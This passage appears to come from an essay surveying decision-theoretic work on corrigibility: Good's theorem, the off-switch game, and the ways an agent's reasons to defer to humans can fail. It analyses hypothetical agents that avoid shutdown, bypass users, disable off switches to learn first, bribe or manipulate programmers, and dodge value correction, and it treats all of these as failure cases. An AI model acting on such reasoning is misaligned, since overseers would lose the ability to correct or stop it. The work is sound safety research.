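To prove it, let f\* be the act that is best now. Since f\* is still available after the agent learns Eᵢ, the best act given Eᵢ is at least as good as f\* given Eᵢ. Each term on the left is therefore at least p(Eᵢ) × EU(f\* | Eᵢ), and these amounts add up to EU(f\*). Learning is strictly better if the agent has any chance of learning something that makes another act better than f\*. Skyrms reports in *The Value of Knowledge* that the philosopher Frank Ramsey sketched a version of this result in two manuscript pages in the 1920s.

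The left side assumes that the agent expects to be dynamically consistent, meaning that after each event it will choose the act that it now considers best given that event. According to Skyrms, the agent must be certain that it will conditionalize and then choose the act with the highest expected utility. In one of Skyrms's examples, your captor is about to insert a "mindworm" into your brain, which will make you update on the opposite of whatever you observe. If the agent with the job expected this to happen to it, it would expect to do the smaller task after good news and the job after bad news. Learning first would then be worth 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 0 = 3, and the agent would give up as much as 7 to avoid it.

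Skyrms shows that the theorem also holds for kinds of learning less structured than conditionalization, as long as the agent trusts its later probabilities. For example, on the supposition that it will later give a claim a probability of 0.7, it must now give the claim the same probability.

Getting the information must also leave the agent's options and what they lead to unchanged. Skyrms recalls a film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and strikes it to make sure that it is, which uses it up. Good's theorem can also fail for other reasons, such as when the evidence doesn't form a partition.

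It also fails for evidential decision theory, as Skyrms shows with Newcomb's problem. You can take an opaque box alone or together with a transparent box containing $1,000. A predictor has put $1 million in the opaque box if it expected you to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. Suppose it is right 90% of the time, even about people who look inside the opaque box first. Under evidential decision theory, you should take the opaque box alone, which has an expected value of $900,000. But if you look first, you will take both boxes whatever you see, since this gets you an extra $1,000. Taking both is evidence that the opaque box is empty, so the expected value of looking is only $101,000, and the theory implies that you should not look.

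### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives a robot three options. It can act at once without asking the person, propose the action and wait, or switch itself off. If it waits, the person either allows the action or switches the robot off. The action has some value U to the person, which may be negative, and switching off is worth 0. The robot receives the same payoff as the person but has only a probability distribution over U. A rational person knows whether U is negative and allows the action only if it isn't.

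Let G be the action's expected gains, which is the probability that U is positive times its average value when it is. Let L be the expected losses, which is the probability that U is negative times the average size of the loss. Acting at once is worth G − L, while waiting is worth G because the person blocks every loss and allows every gain. Waiting beats the next best option by the smaller of G and L. If the robot thinks the action could be good or bad, G and L are both positive, so it strictly prefers to wait.

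Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the paper, later illustrated the game with a robot deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. The table shows what two robots expect if each treats every value in its range as equally likely.

| Value of the hotel to Alice | Expected gains | Expected losses | Book at once | Ask Alice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between −40 and 60 | 0.6 × 30 = 18 | 0.4 × 20 = 8 | 10 | 18 |
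| Between −10 and 90 | 0.9 × 45 = 40.5 | 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 | 40 | 40.5 |

The second robot is 90% sure that Alice would like the hotel. It still asks her, although it gains only 0.5 by doing so.

These robots aren't indifferent to shutdown, as a compensated agent is. They want Alice to be able to stop them because her decision depends on whether the hotel is good for her. If lightning were to switch the robot off half the time, waiting would be worth only half as much as acting, and the robot would never strictly prefer it to both of the alternatives. (Thorstad's argument that a shutdown request is evidence of harm relies on the same connection.)

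People also make mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. They model a person who sometimes decides wrongly, mostly when little is at stake. If the robot's beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of waiting is

σ² × sensitivity − |μ| × p(correction).

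A correction is a decision that overrules the robot's best guess. Sensitivity is how quickly the person becomes more likely to allow the action as U rises, averaged over the robot's beliefs. The robot has more reason to wait if it is unsure about U and the person responds to U. If the person decides by tossing a coin, sensitivity is zero, and a robot whose mean estimate of U is 10 expects to lose 0.5 × 10 = 5 by waiting. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to any beliefs and any pattern of mistakes by the person, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

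Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated a robot serving customers who give noisy reports of their preferences, and found that the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Making it less sure than that gave it more reason to wait but reduced the value it produced, especially when it had many actions to choose from.

### Agents that would rather not know

Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, argues that real AI agents may not meet the assumptions behind these results; for example, they may not value learning. Rhoda, the cautious agent in the Allais problem, turned down free information. Agents with imprecise beliefs, represented by a set of probability functions, can also turn it down. Bradley and Steele, in *Can free evidence be bad?*, show that Good's theorem doesn't extend to such agents under the plausible decision theories for them, although the result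 depends on how the agent approaches a series of choices.

According to Neth, cautious agents avoid information because they give extra weight to the risk that it will mislead them. Suppose a robot values gambles as Rhoda does. The hotel is worth 10 to Alice with probability 0.9 and −5 otherwise, and her answer is wrong 10% of the time whether the hotel is good or bad. After a "yes", the robot would book. After a "no", the hotel is equally likely to be good or bad. Booking is then worth −5 + 0.5² × 15 = −1.25 to the robot, so it would do nothing.

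| Plan | Chance of −5 | Chance of 0 | Chance of 10 | Value to the cautious robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Book without asking | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 | −5 + 0.9² × 15 = 7.15 |
| Ask, then decide | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.81 | −5 + 0.99² × 5 + 0.81² × 10 ≈ 6.46 |

The cautious robot books without asking. An expected-utility maximizer would lose nothing by asking, since it would book after either answer.

But caution alone doesn't stop a robot from deferring in the original game. If Alice never makes a mistake and the robot carries out her decision, asking turns every loss into zero and leaves every gain unchanged. The robot does at least as well by asking as by booking, whatever the hotel is worth to her, so its attitude to risk makes no difference. Neth notes that aversion to information matters if the robot hears Alice's answer and then makes its own choice.

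An expected-utility maximizer may also avoid information if it isn't certain that it will conditionalize, as Neth argues in *Rational Aversion to Information*. Suppose the smaller task in the earlier example is worth only 0.1. If the agent conditionalizes, learning how the job will go raises its expected utility from 10 to 10.05. If something like the mindworm affects it, its expected utility is only 0.05. So the agent should refuse to learn if the chance of this is more than 0.5%. However small the chance is, we can lower the value of the smaller task until the agent should refuse.

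Agents have good reason to doubt that they will always conditionalize. Neth cites a 1990 proof that exact conditionalization is NP-hard in Bayesian networks, a standard way of representing probabilities. NP-hard problems are at least as hard as a large class of problems for which nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. Even approximate conditionalization is NP-hard, and if some of the quantities are continuous, no general method for computing conditional probabilities exists. Agents are also physical systems that can malfunction, and a capable agent would presumably know this.

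The hardness results concern worst cases, so an agent may still update exactly on most problems it meets. A slight doubt about whether it will update correctly also matters only when the information is worth very little. But an agent that is confident in its plan expects to gain very little by asking people, so even a slight doubt could stop it from asking.

### A small chance of a wrong answer

Neth's other argument applies even to agents that are certain to conditionalize. Suppose that Alice's answer fails to match her real preference with probability ε, whether she would like the hotel or not. For the robot that is 90% sure she would like it, deferring is now worth

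0.9 × (1 − ε) × 45 − 0.1 × ε × 5 = 40.5 − 41ε.

Booking immediately is still worth 40, so the robot stops deferring once ε exceeds 0.5/41, or about 1.2%. The threshold is this low because a mistaken "no" loses the robot 45 on average, while asking a perfectly reliable Alice would gain it only 0.5.

A robot that would otherwise act defers only while Alice's error rate, ε, is below L/(G + L), its expected losses divided by the sum of its expected gains and losses. For the less confident robot this threshold is 8/26, so it defers until Alice is wrong about 31% of the time. If Alice makes any mistakes, however rarely, a robot that is confident enough won't defer to her.

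Suppose Alice is wrong 2% of the time. The confident robot could ask her, hear "no", and book anyway. After a "no", the chance that she would like the hotel is only about 0.16, but booking is still worth about 2.8 on average, because she would gain much more from a hotel she liked than lose from one she didn't. Asking and then ignoring her answer is worth 40, and deferring is worth 39.68. This robot is dynamically consistent and satisfies every assumption of Good's theorem, so it is willing to learn Alice's answer. But deferring also means giving up the option of booking after a "no", and the theorem applies only to agents that keep all their options.

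Neth's figure assumes that Alice is as likely to be wrong when a lot is at stake as when little is. Suppose she answers at random if the hotel is worth between −2 and 2 to her, and always answers correctly otherwise. She is still wrong 2% of the time, but her mistakes now reduce the expected value of deferring by only 0.02, to 40.48, so the robot defers. Designers would therefore need to know how much is at stake when people make mistakes, as well as how often they make them. Neth's examples include noise on the line, lying and self-deception, any of which can lead to mistakes when the stakes are high.

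Neth accepts that it can be reasonable for a robot not to defer to someone whose answers are unreliable, if the robot started with sensible probabilities. But the designers made the robot uncertain because they couldn't write down what people want, and it is presumably just as hard to write down the right initial probabilities. If they get those probabilities wrong, the robot may confidently carry out a plan to stop climate change that permanently turns the sky orange, as in Russell's example. Designers could try to make the robot ignore the possibility of misleading answers, but it would then be bad at tasks that require an accurate view of people, such as playing the negotiation game Diplomacy.

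### When neither side knows everything

An AI system may also know things about the situation that the person doesn't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) shows that in that case the system may avoid shutdown even if it shares the person's goals and the person is perfectly rational.

In their main example, a user wants an AI assistant to delete some files. The user knows which version of the operating system is running, and the assistant knows whether it has legacy or modern code for the task. All four combinations of operating system and code are equally likely. The table shows the value of running the code in each case. Not running it is worth 0.

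| Operating system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always asks, a user with version 1.0 expects −1 from running the code, so they refuse and get 0. A user with version 2.0 expects 2 and agrees. The average payoff is 1. If the assistant instead runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, the average rises to (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 1.75. The assistant bypasses the user because the user doesn't know which code the assistant has, and a user with version 1.0 would turn down legacy code that works.

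If one side knows everything the other knows, it can make the decision alone without any loss. So an assistant never needs to defer to a less-informed person. It can always defer to a better-informed person, or to one it can tell everything it has observed. In the file example, a fully informed user would refuse both harmful combinations, and the average would rise to 2.

Garber and colleagues construct a case where giving people more information makes the assistant defer to them less often.

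| Operating system | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | 3 |
| Version 2.0 | 3 | 3 |

If the user sees only the first digit of the version number, the assistant does best by always asking. The user then agrees only if the version is 2.0, and the average payoff is 1. If the user sees the whole number, the assistant should ask about code B but run code A without asking, for an average payoff of 8/6, or about 1.33. The user can then pick out the one combination that loses 5, but only if the assistant asks only when it has code B. In other cases, the assistant defers less because it has less information or can send more messages. Being able to send one more message can make an assistant that always asked almost never ask.

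In these examples, the assistant bypasses the user only when doing so raises the payoff they share, so the user loses nothing. But an assistant with a mistaken idea of the payoff would also bypass the user, who may not have the information to notice.

### Fully updated deference

As an agent learns what people want, it loses its reason to defer to them. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* describes an AI that thinks one of three utility functions is the true one. It starts to pursue the first, sees its programmers reach for the shutdown button, and concludes that the true function must be the second or the third. Suppose those two are equally likely, and that pursuing the true function is worth 100 while pursuing a wrong one is worth nothing. Here are some illustrative values for its options.

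| Option | Expected utility |
|---|---|
| Guess which function is true and pursue it | 50 |
| Compromise between the two | 50 |
| Shut down and let people pursue what they want | 60 |
| Avoid shutdown, learn more from people, then pursue the true function | 95 |

The AI resists shutdown because it has the last option. Without that option, it would shut down, even though people would achieve less than it could if it knew what to pursue. It can resist before it has finished learning, because it can foresee that it will learn and plan accordingly.

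Good's theorem strengthens this objection, because an agent that can keep gathering free information expects to do at least as well as one that has to act now. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had already noted this limitation of their model, in which the person's decision is the robot's only source of information. With other sources, they wrote, the robot might disable its off switch, learn what it needs to know, and then decide. If the less confident hotel robot could learn Alice's exact preferences from her diary, it would get 18 without asking her, the same as it would get by deferring if she never made mistakes. If she were wrong 2% of the time, it would get only 17.48 by deferring.

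Arbital discusses a proposal to make the AI believe that it can't learn the true function by observing people. An AI that believed this would have no reason to think that people's decisions reflect the true function, and so no reason to defer to them. If the AI can never resolve some of its uncertainty, it will average over the remaining possibilities and act as if the average were a fixed utility function.

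None of this matters if the AI ends up with the right goal. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates the danger with an AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. The AI doesn't know the colour, but it doesn't need to let people take over to find out. It can ask them, and then fight off any attempt to stop it.

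In the same article, Russell replies that this AI is certain of something badly wrong, which could happen only if its designers had given every other goal a probability of zero. An AI with a broader range of hypotheses would act cautiously, ask permission and keep observing. Russell adds that "keep observing" is itself an action, so in the off-switch game the AI would propose it and let people refuse, unless it was already certain what they would decide. If the AI ended up with a goal that gave people 99.9% of what they could have had, they would probably still be much better off than through their own efforts.

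Yudkowsky answers that an AI can stop deferring before it is certain. It stops once it no longer expects to find evidence that justifies the effort of looking for it, and it can predict that this will happen. He thinks that any learning rule people currently know how to state would leave the AI with a goal far from human values. An AI with a perfect rule wouldn't need correction, but it still wouldn't accept it, and if the designers had left out one line of code, the AI wouldn't let them add it.

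As Astral Codex Ten concludes, they seem to disagree about whether an AI could end up with a wrong model of human preferences that it can't correct. Russell's reply is convincing if the AI starts with hypotheses that include the truth and interprets people's behaviour correctly. But designers want a shutdown button partly in case they have got either of these wrong. Carey's faulty system, for example, ignores the person because of a sign error.

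According to Arbital, to fix this, the AI would have to conclude when people try to shut it down that its own reasoning will reach the wrong answer even after considering all the evidence, including their attempt to stop it. An agent that trusts its own updating can't easily believe this, because it expects its later conclusions to be better informed than its current ones.

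## Kinds of learning that break the formal assumptions

An agent has good reason to trust its later conclusions over its current ones only if it learns in an orderly way. The theorems on dynamic consistency assume that the agent learns which event in a partition is true, that it considered every possibility beforehand, that its values stay the same, and that its choices give it no evidence about things it can't influence. Any of these assumptions can fail, even for an agent that trusts its own ability to update.

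### Evidence that doesn't form a partition

Suppose states 1, 2 and 3 are equally likely. An agent learns "1 or 2" in state 1, "2" in state 2, and "2 or 3" in state 3. It can take a bet that pays 3 in state 2 and loses 2 otherwise. Before learning anything, the agent values the bet at (3 − 2 − 2)/3, or about −0.33, so it rejects the bet.

| True state | What the agent learns | Value of the bet after learning | What the bet really pays |
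|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 or 2 | 0.5 | −2 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 2 or 3 | 0.5 | −2 |

The agent accepts the bet whatever it learns, but beforehand it would have given up as much as 0.33 to avoid learning. The stakes are the same as for the businessman with three candidates, though this agent receives overlapping evidence and conditionalizes on it, whereas he only reasoned from overlapping suppositions.

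The agent initially gives state 2 a probability of 1/3, but its later probabilities average 2/3. *On the Consistency among Prior, Posteriors, and Information Sets (Extended Abstract)* (2019) links dynamic inconsistency to this kind of mismatch.

*Game Theory Without Partitions, and Applications to Speculation and Consensus* (Geanakoplos 2021, first circulated in 1989) contains an example with the same structure. Its agents take signals at face value, unlike Sherlock Holmes, who noticed that a dog *hadn't* barked. If the agent with the bet knew how its signals arise, it would realize that it learns "1 or 2" only in state 1. Geanakoplos fixes this by grouping the states that produce the same signal and conditionalizing on the group. Here every state produces a different signal, so the agent would always know which state it was in. It would bet only in state 2, for an average gain of 1.

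The Monty Hall problem needs the same repair. A prize is behind one of three doors. You pick door 1, and a host who knows where the prize is opens one of the other doors that hides nothing, choosing at random if neither hides the prize. If he opens door 3 and you conditionalize only on "the prize isn't behind door 3", doors 1 and 2 seem equally likely. But he would certainly have opened door 3 if the prize were behind door 2, and would have done so only half the time if it were behind door 1. Door 2 is therefore twice as likely. *Belief Revision from Probability* (2023) stresses that you also learn that you received this evidence. It proposes that if two possible bodies of evidence are compatible, one must entail the other. "The prize is behind door 1 or 2" and "the prize is behind door 1 or 3" violate this restriction because they are compatible but neither entails the other.

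Geanakoplos shows that three conditions, together weaker than a partition, are enough to stop extra information from hurting an agent that takes signals at face value. First, the agent must never rule out the true state. Second, if it rules out a state, it must also rule out that state in every state it still considers possible. Third, its possible bodies of evidence must be nested, meaning that if two overlap, one contains the other. If any of these conditions fails, the agent does worse with the information than without it in at least one decision.

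But an agent that meets all three can still abandon its plans. Suppose it notices when someone presses its shutdown button, but doesn't notice when nobody does. The probability of a press is 0.5, and preparing for shutdown gains 3 if someone presses the button and loses 2 if nobody does. The agent's best plan is to prepare only after a press, which has an expected value of 1.5. But if nobody presses the button, the agent still thinks the probability of a press is 0.5, so it prepares anyway. This reduces its expected value to 0.5, the same as if it had learned nothing. To keep to its plan, the agent has to treat the absence of a signal as evidence that nobody pressed the button.

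### Forgetting and being copied

The theorems also assume that an agent keeps what it has learned. Schwarz (2025), in *Dynamic Rationality and Disproportionate Belief*, considers what happens if it can't. A treasure is equally likely to be in a red, green or blue chest. You look inside the red chest on Monday and the green one on Tuesday. If you find the treasure in either, someone wipes your memory that night and puts you in the state you would be in if the chest had been empty. On Wednesday, you seem to remember two empty chests, no matter where the treasure is.

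If you take these memories at face value, you will always conclude that the treasure is in the blue chest. Suppose instead that only genuine memories count as evidence. If the treasure is in the blue chest, both memories are genuine and you should be almost certain that it is there. Otherwise only one memory is genuine, and your probability for the blue chest should be 1/2. Your probability for blue still rises from 1/3 in both cases, so someone could sell you a bet against blue on Sunday and buy it back for less on Wednesday.

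Schwarz thinks you should consider the three chests equally likely on Wednesday, as if you had learned nothing. Geanakoplos's repair gives the same answer, because all three states produce the same apparent memories and therefore belong in one group. You can work this out only if you know that someone may have tampered with your memory.

Schwarz mainly argues against the view that a rational agent's beliefs should always match its current evidence. Suppose you set up a machine on Monday that will copy your body and surroundings. By Saturday your copy has the same experiences and apparent memories as you. If your current evidence doesn't favour being the original, this view implies that you should now think there is a 50% chance that you are the copy, even though you have learned nothing unexpected. If you paid $0.90 on Monday for a bet that pays $1 if you once went to school, which the copy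 never did, you would now sell it for $0.60, at a certain loss of $0.30. Schwarz argues that you should keep your earlier belief, because nothing you learned was relevant to it by your own earlier standards.

Some philosophers object that only your present mental state can determine what you should believe now, since you may no longer have access to your earlier beliefs. Schwarz replies that rules for updating govern how beliefs change over time, not a choice you make afterwards by consulting your old beliefs. This reply seems to suit artificial agents especially well, because their designers can choose how they update. But a process that keeps the original confident that it is the original will leave an exact copy just as confident that it is the original, which a designer who expects many copies to run may not want.

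Schwarz holds that an ideally rational agent never forgets. An agent with limited memory may still benefit from discarding information it doesn't expect to need, but then it can't be sure it will carry out plans that depend on that information.

### Possibilities the agent hadn't conceived of

Savage's theory starts from a complete list of states. An agent that has never conceived of an event E can't rank acts that differ only on E, because it doesn't distinguish E from anything else. So when it later learns E, it has no earlier conditional preference for its new preference to match, and no earlier probability p(A | E) to adopt.

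An agent might think its programmers will either leave it running, with probability 0.8, or shut it down, with probability 0.2, and then realize that they could retrain it instead. Conditionalization can't introduce this possibility, since it only removes possibilities and rescales the probabilities of those that remain. Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, notes that orthodox Bayesianism doesn't specify how an agent should change its beliefs here, because it treats all learning as updating prior beliefs.

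Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, propose a rule that preserves the relative probabilities of the old events. As *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) states it, for any events E and F that the agent could already describe,

p₁(E)/p₁(F) = p₀(E)/p₀(F),

where p₀ and p₁ are its probabilities before and after it becomes aware of more. If the agent gives retraining a probability of 0.5, it must reduce the other two to 0.4 and 0.1, which keeps the ratio at four to one. The name fits because conditionalizing the new probabilities on the old possibilities gives back the old probabilities.

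The rule doesn't determine how much probability to assign to retraining. *Reverse Bayesianism and Act Independence* (Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum, 2021) adds an assumption that narrows the choice. Karni and Vierø also assume that the agent's ranking of lotteries doesn't depend on which acts it is considering, so discovering a new option doesn't change its attitude to known risks.

Together, these assumptions preserve some of the agent's earlier preferences. If two acts have the same consequences in every new possibility, the difference between their expected utilities shrinks in proportion to the probability left for the old possibilities, so the agent ranks them the same way as before. If their consequences differ in a new possibility, the ranking can reverse. This reversal doesn't break an earlier plan, because the agent had no plan for that possibility.

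#### When the old ratios should change

Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, ask whether conservative updating extends to propositions an agent hadn't previously considered. According to a Stockholm University abstract for a talk on their work, they argue that reverse Bayesianism isn't generally fitting and that the arguments for it aren't compelling, and they defend a more restricted principle.

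An example shows why one might want to restrict reverse Bayesianism. Suppose the agent has never considered that its work could pollute a river. Once it does, it gives pollution a probability of 0.5, and thinks its programmers would shut it down with probability 0.9 if there were pollution and 0.2 if there weren't. The probability of shutdown should then be 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.55. But "shut down" and "leave running" are both old events, so reverse Bayesianism keeps their ratio at one to four and the probability of shutdown at 0.2.

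A defender could say that the agent both became aware of pollution and updated on whatever made pollution seem likely. *Unforeseen Evidence* allows for this, since the beliefs we observe afterwards can reflect ordinary updating as well as greater awareness. This reply saves the rule but makes it less useful for predicting what an agent will believe after a discovery. Roussos also divides the process in two, and argues that counterexamples from the philosopher Anna Mahtani show that we need a theory of how awareness changes before we can say how to extend the old beliefs.

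Other economists have loosened the rule. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) allow a discovery to eliminate states that the agent had considered possible. Schipper (2025) considers an agent that has several candidate priors and isn't fully confident in the one it uses. Becoming aware of something new can make the agent switch to another prior, so it may not look like a reverse Bayesian even though it updates each prior as a reverse Bayesian would.

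An agent can expect to be surprised without knowing what will surprise it. In *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility* (2024), an agent samples objects it has never heard of. It can't assign a probability to drawing a particular unknown object, but it can assign one to the third object being the same as the first, or to the third object being new. A shutdown agent could likewise reserve some probability for "something I haven't thought of" and plan to pause if that happens. But reserving that probability doesn't give it a separate preference for each thing that might turn up.

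An agent can also become aware of a possibility because someone else mentions it. *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness* (2025) notes that in games, a player may do this strategically. A player who simply assigns the new possibility some probability could end up with beliefs that don't fit the other's incentives. The paper avoids this by applying reverse Bayesianism only to possibilities that the player can't rule out after considering those incentives. An agent that people can correct needs a similar safeguard, since anyone might tell it about an outlandish danger to influence it.

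### Uncertainty about values

Replacing an agent's utility function usually makes the agent dynamically inconsistent, as when the programmers replaced UN with US after the button press. The inconsistency disappears if the agent has been uncertain all along about which utility function is correct and treats the change as learning. In *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, Armstrong (2015) works out when such an agent has no motive to influence what it learns.

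The agent values each possible world by averaging its utility under each utility function, weighted by the probability that the function is correct in that world. In Armstrong's example, the agent considers two utility functions equally likely to be correct, one that values baking cakes and one that values causing deaths. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it can first ask its programmer which function is correct.

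If both answers are equally likely, asking is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2, because the agent will then do whatever is right. If it doesn't ask, it causes three deaths, which has an expected value of only 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, so it asks. But an agent that judged its later acts by its current values would give half weight to the cake it might bake and to the deaths it might cause. It would value asking at only 1, so it would not ask.

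Even the agent that evaluates its later acts correctly can go wrong if it can predict the programmer's answer. Suppose it knows that the programmer will say "cake", but its values stay evenly split until it asks. Asking is now worth 1 and not asking is still worth 1.5, so it avoids the question. If it could bake three cakes or cause only one death, it would be eager to ask, and might sacrifice something to do so.

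We could remove this motive by requiring that no action change the expected probability that a given utility function is correct. Armstrong calls this requirement "conservation of expected ethics". An agent that expects to hear "cake" must then already believe that cakes are right, so it gains nothing by staying ignorant. It can still learn, since a probability of 0.5 can go to 0 or 1, but its actions can't change the average result.

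This isn't quite enough. Suppose the agent can make either three of one thing or one of the other, where the two things are cakes and deaths, and will learn which is easier before it acts. Without advice on values, it will do the easier thing, which has an expected value of 1.5. If it asks, a reliable source will tell it that the harder thing is the right one. It would then do the harder thing once, which is worth only 1, so it doesn't want to ask. Yet cakes and deaths remain equally likely to be right on average, whether it asks or not.

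The requirement must therefore hold given any fact h. For every utility function u and action a,

E[p(u is correct | h, a)] = p(u is correct | h).

If the agent knows that asking would lead it to reject deaths whenever they are easier, it must already reject them on the supposition that they are easier, so it has nothing to lose by asking. It also has no special desire to learn its values, and learns them only to make better decisions.

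Armstrong's condition is a version of act-independence. It fails if the agent counts whatever its programmer says as correct, because the agent can then choose when to ask, whom to ask and how to phrase the question. Armstrong suggests that such an agent might ask people when they are tired, or bribe them. He doesn't know how to build an agent that meets the condition, and he suspects the condition may be too strong to be useful.

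Armstrong's alternative extends utility indifference, with its compensation term, to any approved change of values. The agent then has no reason to prevent or encourage the change. But it will give up anything it will value later for the slightest gain now, like the compensated agent that dismantled its shutdown equipment. He accepts this as a consequence of indifference.

### Averaging present and future values

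The philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposes in *Choosing for Changing Selves* that people whose values may change should maximize an average of their present and future utilities. The philosopher Simon Goldstein applies this idea to corrigibility in a draft paper.

Goldstein imagines an AI that has made 500 paperclips, each worth 1 to it. If it keeps its goal, it will make 500 more. If it lets people change the goal, it will make 500 staples, each worth 10 under the new utility function.

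| Choice | Value by present goal | Value by future goal | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep making paperclips | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Accept the new goal | 500 | 5,000 | 2,750 |

An ordinary maximizer compares 1,000 with 500 and resists the change, while the averaging agent accepts it. Goldstein sees the method's main advantage as covering any change of goal, not just shutdown.

But the agent accepts only because staples count for ten times as much as paperclips. If each staple were worth 1, the average would be 500 and the agent would refuse. The agent also gains by having people give it an easier goal, or by changing its own utility function so that each paperclip is worth 10. Goldstein recognizes this problem and suggests two remedies.

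One option is to give less weight to future utility functions that assign higher values. The agent is indifferent when the weight λ on its present goal satisfies 1,000 = 500λ + 5,000(1 − λ), which gives λ of about 0.89. If each staple is worth 100, λ rises to about 0.99. Learning can make these weights wrong, just as it can make a fixed payoff for shutdown wrong. If the agent learns that it could make more than 500 further paperclips, it will resist the change to its goal, and if it learns that it could make fewer, it will try to cause the change.

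The other remedy is to count future values only when evaluating acts that take little effort. The agent would accept a change that people offered, but it would use only its present goal to judge a scheme that took more effort to bring one about. Goldstein admits that the agent might use many small manipulations, each below the effort threshold. The agent could also value a series of easy acts differently from the single plan they make up. Goldstein suggests setting a separate threshold for each time and comparing the effort of a longer plan with the sum of these thresholds.

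Averaging also leaves the agent dynamically inconsistent. Goldstein assumes that the agent gives no weight to its old goal after the change, since otherwise people could change its goals only to a limited extent. Suppose the agent can then melt down the 500 paperclips to make 20 staples. It would do so, because this gains 200 by the new goal. Before the change, with equal weights on the two goals, the same plan would lower its average by 150, because it loses half of 500 and gains half of 200. The agent would therefore accept the new goal but might first lock the paperclips away so that it couldn't melt them down later.

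### Choices that are evidence

A plan can also be hard to follow when nothing relevant is learned and values stay the same. Schwarz's *More on dynamic consistency in CDT* discusses a variant of Newcomb's problem in which you take one box or both. The first box contains $100 if a predictor expected you to take only that box, and the second is empty. You can also toss a fair coin to decide. The predictor can foresee your choice but not how the coin will land, so if you toss it, each prediction is equally likely.

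Before opening the box, you bet on whether the predictor was right about how many boxes you took. A bet that the prediction was right wins $25 or loses $75, and a bet that it was wrong wins $75 or loses $25.

| Plan | If the prediction is one box | If the prediction is two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| One box, bet it is right | $125 | −$75 |
| One box, bet it is wrong | $75 | $75 |
| Two boxes, bet it is right | $25 | $25 |
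| Two boxes, bet it is wrong | $175 | −$25 |
| Toss the coin, bet it is right | $75 on average | −$25 on average |
| Toss the coin, bet it is wrong | $125 on average | $25 on average |

Suppose you use causal decision theory and have to choose a whole plan. Whether you settle on one box or two, the prediction presumably matches your choice, so you would do better to switch and bet that the prediction is wrong. The only plan you can settle on without preferring another is to toss the coin and bet that the prediction is wrong, which is worth $75 on average.

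Now suppose you make the choices one at a time. If you take one box, you will be confident that the prediction was right and will bet accordingly. Knowing this, you expect $125 from taking one box and only $25 from taking two, so taking one box is stable. Taking two boxes and tossing the coin are also stable, but they are worth $25 and $75. Schwarz thinks you should choose the best of the stable acts, so you should take one box, even though you would have chosen a different plan in advance.

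You also do better without the power to choose a plan, because a predictor who knows you will toss the coin is less likely to put money in the box. For any given contents of the box, that power would let you do at least as well. An agent that could bind its later choices should decline to do so here, whereas Rhoda would have gained by committing herself to take the million.

In an earlier post, *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory*, Schwarz argues that you should treat your future choices like someone else's unless you control them now. If you don't control them, comparing whole plans tells you only what would be best if you did. This explains why the conflict isn't a mistake by the agent, but it doesn't make the agent's behaviour easier to predict from its plans. A designer would have to specify which choices the agent controls together. Developers who can run copies of an agent before deciding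 how to treat it may also be able to predict it fairly well.

A more permissive version of causal decision theory accepts any act that is best supposing you choose it, so you may toss the coin and follow the plan. Schwarz shows that, outside some unusual cases, you could carry out any plan you could choose under this version.

A commenter on the newer post describes a harder case. You choose box A, B or C, and may then pay $60 to exchange it for the next one in the cycle. A predictor leaves the box you will end up with empty, puts $100 in the next one, and puts a $100 debt in the one before. Once you have a box, the next one is worth $100 more than yours whether the predictor expected you to keep yours or to switch. So you pay $60 to switch and end up with an empty box. Beforehand, you would have preferred to choose that box and keep it, so the only plans you would consider are plans to keep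 your first box, and you won't follow any of them.

Schwarz answers that you can't rationally settle on any of the boxes, because the next one always looks better, so you should remain undecided or choose at random. You should then keep your box if the predictor can't foresee the result. If it can, Schwarz agrees that you should switch, but still finds the case worrying.

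## Agents shaped by training

The theorems on dynamic consistency assume an agent that already has probabilities and a utility function, but developers who train an agent specify neither. Training adjusts the numbers inside a neural network to make rewarded behaviour more likely. The result is a policy, a rule for choosing an action in each situation. The agent may stop on request in situations like those in training but carry on in others, and further training can change its policy again. Nothing guarantees that a single prior and utility function would produce all of these choices.

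Even if training gives an agent a reward function to maximize, its behaviour in training may not reveal which one. Thorstad discusses a 2023 result by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar, who treat every reward function that fits the best behaviour in training as equally likely. They consider an agent in a new situation where it can either shut down or go somewhere it can keep returning to. If a reward function favours shutting down, swapping its rewards for these two outcomes produces one that favours carrying on, as long as the agent cares almost as much about later rewards as about immediate ones. The more places the agent could go, the smaller the share of functions that favour shutdown. Thorstad objects that trained agents generalize. A model that has learned not to steal garden snakes probably won't steal an albino snake, even if it never met one in training. That seems right for current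 language models, but it means we have to test how an agent's attitude to shutdown generalizes.

### Interrupting an agent while it learns

Interruptions can also affect what the agent learns. Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, give the example of a warehouse robot that earns more for carrying boxes in from outside than for sorting them indoors. When it rains, which is half the time, people shut the robot down and carry it inside. The robot may learn to stay indoors, although its designers never wanted that.

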